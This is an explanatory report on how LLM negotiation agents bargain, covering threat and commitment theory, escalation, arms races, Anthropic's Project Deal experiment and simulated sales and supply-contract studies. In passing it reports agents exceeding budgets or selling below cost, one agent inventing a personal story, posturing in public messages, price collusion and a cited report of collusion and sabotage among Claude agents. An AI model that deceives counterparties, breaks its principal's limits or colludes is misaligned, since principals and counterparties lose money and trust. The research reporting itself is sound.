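# Strategic behaviour and escalation among autonomous negotiation agents in markets

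## How agents bargain: prices, threats, escalation and arms races

A negotiation agent is software that makes, answers and accepts offers for a person or organisation, called its principal, without asking for approval at each step. The counterparty is the person, firm or other agent on the other side of the deal. Older agents, in share trading and online pricing, mostly follow rules that their owners wrote. Many newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can converse, reason and use tools. Companies and consumers are beginning to let these LLM agents settle prices and contracts.

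When both sides of a deal have an agent, each agent works against the other's principal. Economists have studied this since the 1950s, with unions, governments and house buyers in mind. Most of the ideas needed to understand how software agents interact come from their work.

### How an LLM agent runs a negotiation

*Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of simulated economies of LLM agents, includes a short prompt, the written instructions a model reads before it acts, for two agents bargaining over a single item. The seller's agent sees its private cost, the buyer's agent sees its private value, and both see how many messages remain. On its turn, an agent returns a decision, a price, a public message and a line of reasoning that the other agent never sees. If it accepts, the standing offer takes effect at once. If it rejects, the talks end. On the last message, an agent can only accept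 or reject.

Nobody checks with the principal before an agent's acceptance takes effect, so the limits in the prompt matter a good deal. The central limit is the reservation price, which is the highest price a buyer would pay or the lowest a seller would take. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of LLM negotiators, the rules forbid a buyer's agent to accept a price above its reservation price or to make an offer lower than its last. The agent also has to estimate the seller's reservation price and guess whether the seller's stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Only the researchers see these guesses.

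Neither side knows the other's limit, so, as *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) points out, the agents do not know whether any deal is possible and have to infer it from offers and messages. The messages are free text, so agents can argue, flatter and bluff in them, but they are not the contract. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which deals with supply contracts, the terms are recorded in formal fields that a program can check, separate from the chat. An agent can type any threat into the chat, but whether the threat can be carried out depends on what else the agent or its principal has the power to do.

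### Surplus and outside options

Suppose a seller will take 40 dollars for a used bicycle and a buyer will pay 70. The 30-dollar gap between these reservation prices is the surplus, which a deal divides. At a price p, the seller gains p − 40 and the buyer gains 70 − p, so any price between 40 and 70 leaves both better off than no sale. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that logic alone does not determine which price they will reach, because at every price in the range at least one party would have been willing to concede more, and the other knows it.

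The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that picks the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would have without a deal. If both would have nothing without a deal, the product at price p is (p − 40)(70 − p). It peaks at 225 when the price is 55 and each side gains 15. At a price of 60, it falls to 200. When both sides value money in the same way, the rule gives each side what it would have without a deal and splits the rest evenly.

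A party's outside option is what it gets if the negotiation ends without a deal. If a shop across the street sells the same bicycle for 60, the buyer's reservation price drops from 70 to 60. The surplus shrinks to 20, and the even split falls from 55 to 50. The buyer saves five dollars because he can buy elsewhere, without taking any action against the seller.

### A threat that never has to happen

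Now suppose the seller can hurt the buyer by posting a review on the marketplace that will cost him 10 dollars in later trades and her 2 dollars in time and goodwill. A threat is a statement that one side will harm the other unless it concedes, and carrying out the threat usually also harms the side that made it. If the talks fail and she posts the review, she ends at −2 and he ends at −10.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his rule to bargaining with threats. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, describe the procedure in two stages. Each party first declares what it will do if negotiations break down. The parties then settle on an efficient deal and share the gains over that breakdown point. For the bicycle, the product to maximise becomes

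(p − 40 + 2)(70 − p + 10) = (p − 38)(80 − p)

which peaks halfway between 38 and 80, at 59. The seller now gains 19 and the buyer 11. The two gains still add up to 30, because the review never goes up. Four dollars have changed hands on the strength of something that did not happen.

Kohlberg and Neyman credit Lloyd Shapley with a shortcut for calculating the shares. Each side gets half the total, plus or minus half the difference in threat power. Here the total is 30 and the difference is 10 − 2 = 8, so the seller gets 15 + 4 = 19 dollars and the buyer gets 15 − 4 = 11. Each dollar the threat would cost the seller lowers her share as much as each dollar of harm to the buyer raises it. If the marketplace fined abusive reviewers, with an expected fine of 6 dollars, her threat would be worth only one dollar and the price would be 56. Kohlberg and Neyman also work out a case in which a regulator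 can block the output of a great many people. If blocking it for no good reason brings a punishment worth half the lost output, the regulator's position is worth only a quarter as much as before.

If the buyer can post an equally damaging review of the seller at the same cost, the two threats cancel and the price goes back to 55. But if talks break down and both carry out their threats, each now loses 12 dollars, whereas before, a breakdown cost them only the missed sale.

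The figure of 59 assumes that both parties know all four numbers, but LLM agents in the set-ups above do not. If the buyer values the bicycle at 45, he will refuse 59 despite the threatened review, since the most he would pay to get the bicycle and avoid the review is 55. Under the rule, talks also never break down, because the second stage always ends in a deal. The buyer must also believe the seller's threat. He has reason to doubt it, because once he has left, posting the review costs her 2 dollars and brings her nothing. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that this problem of enforcement is much less serious when the same two parties deal repeatedly than in Nash's one-off setting.

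### Why threats need commitment

A threat is credible when its target has reason to expect the other side to carry it out. Schelling argues that the threatener can make a threat credible by giving up some of her own freedom. She does not want to carry it out, either before or after the event, so she has to commit herself in advance. In his best-known illustration, a house is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than 16,000. He forfeits 5,000 if he does. Once the seller sees the bet, she can take 16,000 or keep the house.

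The penalty only has to exceed what keeping one's word would cost, as Schelling (1980) shows in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Suppose the bicycle seller puts down a deposit that she loses unless she posts the review after a refusal. Posting the review costs her two dollars, so she would rather lose a one-dollar deposit than post it, but a three-dollar deposit is large enough to make posting worthwhile.

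A seller who can commit herself in this way can push the price well past 59. If she has visibly bound herself to a take-it-or-leave-it price of 69, a buyer who cares only about money will pay it. If she has also bound herself to post the review when he refuses, she can ask 79, which is more than the bicycle is worth to him, because paying leaves him 9 dollars down and refusing leaves him 10 down. Schelling distinguishes his kind of threat, which demands one particular outcome, from Nash's, in which the threatener shifts the no-deal point and then accepts whatever efficient bargain follows from it.

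To work, a threat therefore doesn't have to hurt its target more than it hurts the party making it. Under Nash's rule, threatening a review that would hurt the buyer by 10 and the seller by 12 is worthless to the seller, but she can still win with that threat if she has truly committed to carrying it out. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, argues the same about threats between states.

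Schelling listed using a bargaining agent as one way to commit to a position, provided that the agent's instructions are hard to change and the other side can see this. Software seems well suited to the first condition. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) models an LLM pricing agent as a policy that the prompt fixes before play begins, though it allows that more capable agents may adapt during play. The ordinary set-up does not meet the second condition, because the counterparty sees the agent's public message but not its prompt, and so cannot verify a claim such as "My instructions stop at 50". A principal who could prove what the prompt contained would gain bargaining power but lose the chance to back down.

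That loss matters when both sides try to bind themselves. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, with each letter binding once it is signed. If both sign before either letter arrives, there is no sale. In the bicycle example, suppose the seller has committed to accept at least 60 dollars and to follow a refusal with the review, while the buyer has committed to pay at most 50. They lose the 30-dollar surplus, and the review costs the seller another 2 dollars and the buyer another 10, for a total loss of 42 dollars over a bicycle worth at most 70. If each side's attempt to bind itself succeeds half the time, independently of the other's, this happens in one negotiation out of four. Both sides would then like to call off the harm, but different ways of doing so favour different sides, and a threatener who relents loses her credibility. One proposal for making such failures less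 harmful is to give agents surrogate goals, which make them treat a harmless threat as seriously as a harmful one.

People handle the risk better than the theory suggests. In Chlaß and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), pairs of participants divided 12 euros. One proposed a split and the other accepted or refused. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum. If both players were purely selfish, the responder would then get 10 euros, but responders committed to roughly half. When both could commit at the same time, both again chose roughly half, and in the late rounds they almost always agreed. Without commitments, pairs were still losing money to refusals at the end. The participants shared a sense of what was fair, which made their commitments compatible. It is an open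 question whether two agents with different makers and opposed instructions share one.

### What is not a threat

Coercion means changing another party's choice by threatening or inflicting harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry excludes mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling, although some people use the word for almost any social pressure. In bargaining, coercion is easy to miss because a threat can sound just like other things a seller might say.

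A seller who says "Sixty, or I sell it to somebody else" is walking away, which leaves the buyer where he was before he saw the bicycle. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout, gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's version of the point, that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but has only made them a poorer offer. Hard cases depend on the baseline against which the customer's loss is measured. If a supplier who has delivered every week for years says that deliveries will stop unless the customer pays more, the customer stands to lose compared with last week, but perhaps not compared with never having met the supplier, unless the customer has since closed off its other sources. Robert Nozick, whom Frankfurt was answering, measured a threat against the normal course of events, a baseline Frankfurt thought too unstable to use.

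A warning is a statement of what the speaker would do anyway. A seller who says she will cut her price if the shop next door does may simply be describing what would then suit her, and Schelling treats such a statement as no more than information about the speaker's incentives. If she threatens to post a bad review, however, she would post it only because she had said she would.

A promise commits a party to its counterparty, who can enforce the promise or waive it. Schelling observes that companies value the right to be sued because nobody would lend to them or sign a contract with them otherwise. Most threats also need a promise not to carry them out if the other party complies. The buyer who pays 59 does so to keep the review from being posted, so he has no reason to pay if he expects her to post it anyway.

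Deception changes what the other side believes about the facts. A seller who falsely says "Another buyer offered me 65" may move the price as far as the review does, without harming anyone if the lie fails. Schelling distinguishes this from posturing about one's resolve. A buyer may announce that he will not go above 16 even though the seller knows he would pay 20. If the seller gives in, it is hard to say that anyone lied. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) gives some idea of how much LLM agents posture. Two agents, one for self-driving cars and one for human drivers, bargained over shares of a road, and on each turn wrote a private note and a public message. The attitude in the two texts matched on only 44.5% of turns. In the most common kinds of mismatch, however, the private and public claims were often the same number,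 so the agents were changing their tone more than their demands. An LLM labelled the attitudes, and the private notes are also generated text, so they do not directly show what the model was computing.

Collusion is coordination among competitors that keeps prices above the competitive level. If two bicycle sellers agree that neither will go below 65, the buyer pays 10 dollars more than the even split, though nobody has threatened or deceived him. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* cites earlier work in which LLM pricing agents, told to pursue a long-run objective, arrived at high prices. Collusion can still involve a threat between the sellers, with each holding to 65 because the other would answer a lower price by going lower still.

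### Escalation

In escalation, each side answers the other's hostile move with a stronger one. Suppose the talks over the bicycle have gone badly. The seller posts her review, which costs her 2 dollars and the buyer 10. He files a complaint with the marketplace, which costs him 3 dollars and her 15. She is now down 17 dollars and he is down 13. In two moves they have lost 30 dollars between them, all that the sale could have gained them, and each has a new grievance.

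Escalation can start even when everyone is rational. A large threat is hard to believe, so Schelling recommends dividing it into a series of small ones, where carrying out the first few makes the rest believable. A landlord who shuts off the utilities is more convincing than one who threatens eviction. But dividing a threat also makes it easy to start carrying out, and puts the threatener's reputation at stake at every step. If the other side reasons the same way, both have a motive to answer each move, with no natural place to stop.

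In the road-sharing experiment, Zhou and colleagues counted how often LLM agents escalated. They ran 1,080 negotiations between two copies of a small model, Gemma3-12B, with at most five rounds each. A deal required the two public claims to add up to no more than the whole road, and 750 negotiations reached one. The researchers recorded an escalation whenever one agent pressed or dismissed the other and the other responded by raising its claim. This happened in all 330 negotiations that broke down and in 2.7% of those that ended in a deal.

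Part of the association between raising claims and breakdown is built into the measure, because a run breaks down only if the claims stay incompatible to the end, and raising a claim is one way to keep them incompatible. The researchers report this as an association, not a cause. A smaller result may be more useful. In the successful runs, agents often answered a pushy message in the same tone but still lowered their claims, so a pushy tone did not prevent a deal when the claims were converging. Anyone supervising such agents would do better to monitor their offers than their tone.

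LLM agents do not always retaliate. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents in a repeated bidding game faced an opponent that had bid slightly too high. One of them worked out the long-run benefit of staying low and held its bid. In ten-round runs, the agents lowered their bids together and came close to the best joint result. The prompt helped by setting low bids as the goal and advising agents to punish only an opponent that exploited them. An operator can evidently write restraint into the instructions, and could as easily write the opposite. Bidders who hold back together also pay less, which comes close to collusion in a market with a seller.

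### Arms races

In an arms race, each side invests in bargaining strength, and the gains largely cancel out while the cost remains. That strength may come from a more capable model, better data, more computing time or special training. In Project Deal, an experiment in which agents traded real goods, some agents were stronger because they ran on more capable models. An arms race can arise without anyone making a threat, if each principal wants a better negotiator than the other has.

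The economist Gordon Tullock's contest is the usual model. Two sides compete for a prize V, here the 30-dollar surplus. The seller spends x, the buyer spends y, and each receives a share of the prize equal to its share of the total spending. The seller's net gain is

V · x/(x + y) − x

She keeps spending until one more dollar brings in just one dollar of extra surplus, which happens when V · y/(x + y)² = 1. The buyer faces the same condition with x and y exchanged. Both hold when x = y = V/4, or 7.50 dollars each. The shares are then equal, so the price is still 55. Each side gets 15 dollars of surplus but has spent half that amount to get it. Economists call the cost of a contest relative to its prize "rent dissipation", which is one half for the bicycle. Dickson et al. (2022), in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests*, treat it as a guide to the likely social loss.

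Both sides would do better to spend nothing and split the surplus, but this is hard to sustain, because if one side spends nothing the other can take almost everything for a few cents. The model assumes that the money buys only a larger share of the surplus. Schelling separated this "distributional" side of bargaining from the "efficiency" side, where the parties look for terms that suit both. An agent that discovers the buyer would happily collect the bicycle next week for a discount has increased the surplus, so spending on that kind of skill is not waste. In practice the same model upgrade probably improves an agent's ability both to claim surplus and to create it, which makes an arms race hard to recognise from the spending alone.

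Contestants are seldom equal. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, examine pairs who differ in strength, in how much they value the prize and in bargaining power. If the seller is stronger, so that each dollar she spends counts for three of the buyer's, perhaps because she already owns a better model, then by the same calculation both spend about 5.63 dollars. The seller takes three quarters of the surplus and the price is 62.50. Total waste falls from 15 dollars to 11.25, but the buyer ends with less than 2 dollars after his costs, against 7.50 in the equal contest.

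If a buyer cannot invest at all, y is zero and the seller's share is x/x, so she takes the whole surplus however little she spends, and the price goes to 70. As Hirshleifer noted in 1989, this happens because success in Tullock's formula depends on the ratio of the two efforts, and any ratio to zero is infinite. If success depends on the difference between them instead, someone who spends nothing can keep something. Suppose the seller's share is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2(x − y))), which is one half when the two spend alike. Against a buyer who spends nothing, her best outlay is about 6.60 dollars, because extra effort beyond that costs more than it wins. The buyer still keeps about 6.30 of the 30 dollars, at a price near 64. The side that spends nothing loses under both formulas, but how much it loses depends on whether a small advantage in skill is enough to take nearly everything, which has to be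 measured.

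## Project Deal: agents of unequal strength trade real goods

For a week in December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put goods belonging to 69 of its employees in San Francisco on sale several times, changing only the agents. This helps measure how much a stronger agent takes from a weaker one. Anthropic's *Project Deal*, by Kevin Troy, Dylan Shields, Keir Bradwell and Peter McCrory, reports the results and was published in April 2026.

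### The office marketplace

Each employee had a budget of 100 dollars, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what the person's agent had earned from sales and minus what it had spent. Before the market opened, Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's prompt. At one participant's request, their agent talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck".

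The agents traded on the company's Slack. They took turns in random order, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer for another agent's item or close a deal. They haggled in ordinary language, with no set format for offers. They did not ask their principals for approval, even during a bidding war. Anthropic does not think anyone should deploy agents this way in the real world.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and interviews. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Anthropic assigned models separately in each mixed market, so one person could have Opus in one and Haiku in the other. Participants could follow one market of each kind on Slack, but they did not know how the markets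 differed or which one would count.

Only the all-Opus market's deals were carried out. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, from more than 500 listed items, and participants then exchanged the goods in person, including snowboards and ping-pong balls. So nobody in Project Deal lost real money to a better agent. The evidence on inequality comes from the two mixed markets, where agents bargained over real possessions but the deals were not carried out. This probably had little effect on the bargaining, because participants gave their instructions without knowing which market would count. It may have had more effect on their opinions afterwards, because they were judging bundles of goods that most of them would never receive.

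### What the stronger model gained

Opus users completed 2.07 more deals than Haiku users on average. Anthropic compared each person's results across the two mixed markets so that people with unusually desirable goods would not distort the figure. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about one in a thousand such experiments (p = 0.001).

Two deals is a lot when participants averaged just over five in each mixed market, counting both purchases and sales. That average is based on counts from dgallitelli, a blogger who worked through the study's technical appendix. The counts add up to 364 deals across the two markets. The evidence is weaker for sales alone. An item was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell if its owner had Opus, but the difference was just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.057).

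It is hard to tell whether the extra deals added to total trade or replaced deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made. The mixed markets averaged 182 deals, close to the 186 in the real market. But Anthropic counted 782 deals across all four markets, which leaves 232 for the second all-Opus market. The two all-Opus markets had identical people, goods and models, yet differed by 46 deals. With that much chance variation, four markets are too few to show whether weak agents reduce trade overall.

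In the two mixed markets, 44 items sold once through an Opus agent and once through a Haiku agent. The Opus agents got 3.64 dollars more on average (p = 0.011). Because the buyers' agents also varied, Anthropic made a second estimate from all 782 deals, comparing sales of the same item and separating the effect of the seller's agent from that of the buyer's. By this estimate, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more for the same item (p = 0.030) and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less (p = 0.015). Both figures are rough. The p-values imply a plausible range of about 30 cents to 5 dollars for the seller's gain and about 50 cents to 4.40 dollars for the buyer's saving.

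The median item sold for 12 dollars and the mean price was 20.05 dollars, so a couple of dollars is a noticeable share of the price. Someone who traded four or five times through the weaker agent would have lost roughly 10 to 13 dollars, not counting deals that never happened.

The most striking price comparison in the study is between pairs of agents. These are the averages for the mixed markets, from dgallitelli's reading of the appendix:

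| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Average price (dollars) | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | 18.63 | 115 |
| Opus | Haiku | 24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Opus | 18.84 | 104 |
| Haiku | Haiku | 19.69 | 52 |

Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers 30% more than Opus buyers did, and dgallitelli takes this as the stronger agents exploiting the weaker ones. The other rows weaken that reading. If strength alone set the price, Haiku sellers facing Opus buyers should have received the lowest prices, yet they got slightly more than Opus sellers got from Opus buyers. The prices are also averages over different goods. If Haiku buyers happened to buy Opus users' more expensive items, the average would rise without anyone bargaining badly. In the item-by-item estimate, replacing an Opus buyer with a Haiku buyer raises the price by 2.45 dollars, less than half the 5.55-dollar gap in the table. The rest of the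 gap may come from the mix of goods, or Haiku may have been an especially weak buyer when it faced Opus.

Anthropic's best-known example is a broken folding bicycle, which went to the same buyer for 65 dollars when Opus sold it and for 38 when Haiku did. That 27-dollar gap is about ten times the average effect. The Opus agent had suggested around 75, the buyer's agent offered 55, and they split the difference. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked 60 dollars and several interested buyers bid it up to 65, while Haiku asked 40 and came down to 35. Both models worked from the same interview with the owner, but their opening prices already differed by 20 dollars, which was most of the final 30-dollar gap. Competing bids also improved the Opus agent's outside option.

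Opus agents may have been better at finding good trading partners as well as at bargaining with them. If so, Anthropic points out, its price estimates could overstate the effect of the model. A user with the weaker agent is worse off either way, but Tullock's contest describes a difference in bargaining strength, not in the ability to find partners.

The published results are prices, not shares of the surplus, so they can't be compared directly with the extreme result of that contest, in which the side that invests nothing loses the whole surplus. The severity of a loss of two or three dollars depends on the gap between the two reservation prices. On a 12-dollar item, a concession of 2.50 dollars is small if the reservation prices are 20 dollars apart, but it is nearly the whole surplus if they are 3 dollars apart.

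### Why the losing side did not notice

After the trading, 61 participants started a survey and 52 finished it. They saw their results from all four markets, without being told about the models, and rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 was the midpoint and either extreme meant the deal was unfair to one side. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus users were 0.217 points more satisfied with their deals on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.378). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked their Haiku bundle higher.

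Anthropic did not design the experiment to find out why, but several features of it would make the loss hard to see. A seller who gets 38 dollars for a broken bicycle has accepted the price, and nothing about the deal itself looks unfair. Participants also could not rate deals that a better agent would have found but theirs missed. When people rank whole bundles, they also care about what is in them, and the agents, working from short interviews, did not always choose well. One agent bought its principal the exact snowboard he already owned. Someone comparing that bundle with another is unlikely to consider whether the agent overpaid by two dollars.

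The participants could at least see four sets of results, but a customer in an ordinary market would see only one and could not know what another agent might have got.

The claim that people did not notice needs some care because it rests on a small survey's failure to detect differences. Of the 28 people, 17 preferred their Opus bundle, which leans in Opus's favour but falls short of the 20 needed for statistical significance. The satisfaction figures are consistent with Opus users being anywhere from about a quarter of a point less satisfied to 0.7 points more satisfied. The fairness ratings are closer to a real null result, although an average near the middle of the scale can also hide complaints in both directions that cancel out. Some of the 28 may well have noticed a problem. Still, Anthropic could not have identified the users with the weaker agent from the survey answers taken together,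 though it could have done so from the record of prices and deals. dgallitelli concludes that a company would have to audit actual outcomes for each tier of model because satisfaction surveys will not reveal the problem, which seems right even if some users did notice.

### Instructions to bargain hard

A user with a weaker model might hope to compensate by telling the agent to be tough. About 41% of participants asked for aggressive bargaining. One told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another participant worried about seeming like a haggler to his coworkers. Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared the results.

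Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than the others, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.778). Aggressive sellers were about 5 percentage points more likely to sell an item, which was not significant either (p = 0.43). They got about 6 dollars more for what they sold, but they had also named asking prices about 26 dollars higher in their interviews. Suppose one seller asks 50 dollars with a minimum of 30 and sells for 40, while another asks 76 with a minimum of 56 and sells for 66. The second seller gets 26 dollars more, even though both agents get a price halfway between the minimum and the asking price. When Anthropic compared sellers by where the price fell in that range, the advantage of the aggressive ones shrank to about 95 cents and was no longer significant (p = 0.275).

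This correction is sensible if aggressive people owned more expensive things. It may remove too much if they asked for more because they were aggressive, since a high opening price is itself a way of bargaining hard. The ruby example suggests that opening prices matter. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but participants chose their own instructions, so the data cannot separate the two explanations. dgallitelli calls prompting a placebo, which goes further than the evidence. Anthropic is more careful, noting that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

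In Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and sent an agent to trade for one they would like. The researchers then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected the negotiating outcome more than the instructions did. But toughness helped a little, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a *Financial Times* story. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

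Project Swap also measured how well the agents knew what their principals wanted. After a chat of about five minutes, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic found that the agents' limited knowledge of their principals' preferences held the market back more than any weakness in trading.

### Colleagues, small stakes and no threats

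Project Deal is good evidence that the choice of model can move money from one user to another, because Anthropic assigned the models randomly and compared the same people and items. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to other markets, because the participants were coworkers who had volunteered and were spending money from their employer, and both models came from one developer. As dgallitelli notes, Anthropic also analysed its own experiment, did not preregister its analysis and has not released the data.

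Given these limits, the gap between stronger and weaker agents could be larger or smaller in other markets. Agents that represent friendly colleagues have little reason to bargain hard, and Anthropic says it did not make the market "especially competitive or adversarial", so a stronger agent might take more where a company is trying to make money from strangers. But Opus was the frontier model and Haiku the smallest, and two rival agents of similar quality would presumably show a smaller gap.

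Random assignment also leaves open who would get the stronger agent in practice. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, quoted by 凤凰网, sees two possibilities. Capable models could give professional bargaining skill to people who lack the time to learn it or the money to hire someone. Or they could widen existing advantages, if the best agents go mainly to the people with the most resources. Project Deal shows why the second possibility matters, but it could not show how likely it is, because it assigned Opus at random among people in an office.

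The experiment provides almost no evidence about threats and escalation. An agent that disliked an offer could refuse it or deal with someone else, which is an outside option and not a threat. It could not post bad reviews or file complaints. Anthropic does not report any agent threatening another, retaliating or backing out of a deal. The cowboy's tears over his worn-out boots are about the closest any agent came to applying pressure, which the *Coercion* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia would class as wheedling.

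The agents made some things up. One that was arranging a free day with a colleague's dog apologised for its slow reply and falsely said it had been busy moving into a new place, where it had "a whole conversation-starting chair situation". Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online, and no money depended on the story. Contrary to dgallitelli's account, the agents did not always pass for human. The one that bought 19 ping-pong balls for 3 dollars said they were a present for itself, Claude.

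The agents behaved well in this market, but the same models might not do so elsewhere. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents in other experiments.

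## Simulated sales and supply contracts between agents with unequal skill and information

Project Deal recorded prices, but nobody knew both sides' true limits, so it could not show what share of the surplus a weaker agent gave up. In a simulation, researchers can set those limits and choose what each agent knows, which helps to separate a lack of skill from a lack of information. However, the goods and their owners are not real.

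### Selling to buyers with a budget

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents negotiate the prices of 50 real products, from electronics to houses. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent saw the wholesale cost, estimated by GPT-4o, and only the buyer's agent saw its budget. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself, with five budgets ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. The 81 pairings produced 20,250 negotiations of at most 30 rounds each.

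To measure the cost of unequal skill, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. Compared with a deal between two strong agents, a weak buyer paid a strong seller 1 to 2% more, and a weak seller got about 7 to 14% less from a strong buyer. These are percentages of the sale price, so the percentage loss of profit is larger. For example, a seller who pays 80 dollars for an item and sells it for 90 instead of 100 loses half her profit. The figures are based on 39 cases that every pairing completed, with an average payment of about 1.4 million dollars, so they mostly reflect house sales.

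The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers facing a GPT-3.5 seller, but by 14.9 points across sellers facing a GPT-3.5 buyer. In Project Deal, however, a better model was worth about as much to a buyer as to a seller.

Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget as a buyer at a rate of 11.8% and sold below cost at a rate of 7.9%. For GPT-3.5, both rates were about 6%. Even o3, the strongest negotiator overall, exceeded its budget at a rate of 2.7%, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini, which closed few deals.

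Other buyers stayed within budget but still did badly. Some paid more than the retail price, typically after they told the seller what they could spend and the seller quoted a price near that figure. The seller had asked for the figure, but the buyers' prompt told them not to reveal their budget unless they had to. Weak buyers with low budgets tended to keep asking for further cuts after the seller had named a final price, until the 30 rounds ran out.

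Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with more to spend bargained less. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the most generous budget than at the tightest. Part of this gap is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. But the dialogues also contain evidence of less bargaining, since agents with ample budgets often accepted the first price they could afford.

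The models behind these scores date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models still differ in how well they bargain. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran a simulated business for a year and bought stock from suppliers. The bargaining score is the share of the available price range that the agent kept, and accepting the supplier's opening quote scores 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.811 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.596. Only 73 of the 12,060 concluded sessions with honest suppliers ended without a deal. These counts exclude the 10.9% of sessions that an agent opened and never returned to.

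### Supply contracts when only the buyer knows demand

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a manufacturer and a retailer negotiate both how many units the retailer will take and how much it will pay in total, whereas a consumer sale settles only the price. Each unit costs 30 to make and sells for 60 in the shop, and unsold units are worth nothing. Demand will average either 80 or 40 units. The retailer knows which, but the manufacturer considers them equally likely.

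An extra unit is worth making if it has at least an even chance of selling, so the best order equals average demand, which is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. The surplus is then about 2,160 with high demand and 960 with low. Suppose the manufacturer would split the surplus evenly with a low-demand retailer and sell it 40 units for 1,680. A high-demand retailer could take that contract too, sell all 40 units for 2,400 and make 720. Any contract for 80 units must therefore leave the high-demand retailer at least 720, or it will do better by pretending that demand is low. Economists call this gain an information rent. Here it is a third of the high-demand surplus, and the retailer gets it without being any better at bargaining.

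The researchers compared the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy and revises its beliefs correctly after every offer. When the manufacturer opens, it proposes a contract that only a high-demand retailer would accept. If the retailer refuses, the manufacturer concludes that demand is low and accepts the retailer's smaller counteroffer. When the retailer opens, the two settle at once. Negotiations in this equilibrium last 1.25 rounds on average.

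Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations. In the main set of 2,160, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible surplus, but they needed 2.98 rounds on average. One reason is that manufacturers who made the first offer asked for 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between the best orders for high-demand and low-demand retailers. Such an offer suits neither kind and does little to reveal which one the manufacturer is dealing with. High-demand retailers sometimes posed as low-demand ones, but not more often in the conditions where doing so is, in theory, most profitable.

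Private information thus delayed these agents' deals more than it prevented them. A profitable contract always existed, so the experiment does not test the harder case in which the two sides must find out whether they should trade at all. It is also unclear how much the delay matters. After deducting the per-round loss of profit set in the prompts, the agents kept only 66.2% of the possible surplus, compared with 96.4% in the equilibrium. But a round between two LLM agents takes seconds, and the researchers treat the discounted figure as a stress test.

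The division of the surplus depended most on which side lost less by waiting. When the retailer lost 60% of its profit with each round and the manufacturer only 10%, in equilibrium the retailer would get about 13% of the surplus, but the LLM retailers got 40%. When the losses were reversed, the retailer's equilibrium share was 91%, but the LLM retailers got 71%. In both cases the agents ended nearer to an even split than the theory predicts. Agents from different companies showed the same tendency. They may share something like the sense of fairness that made human commitments compatible, or they may be bad at using a strong position.

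When each model negotiated with itself, retailers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better in both roles. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when it sold to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. This pattern did not hold between developers. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's top model, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to OpenAI's and Google's top models. Project Deal compared two models from one developer, so its finding that the more capable model wins may not apply when the two sides use models from different developers.

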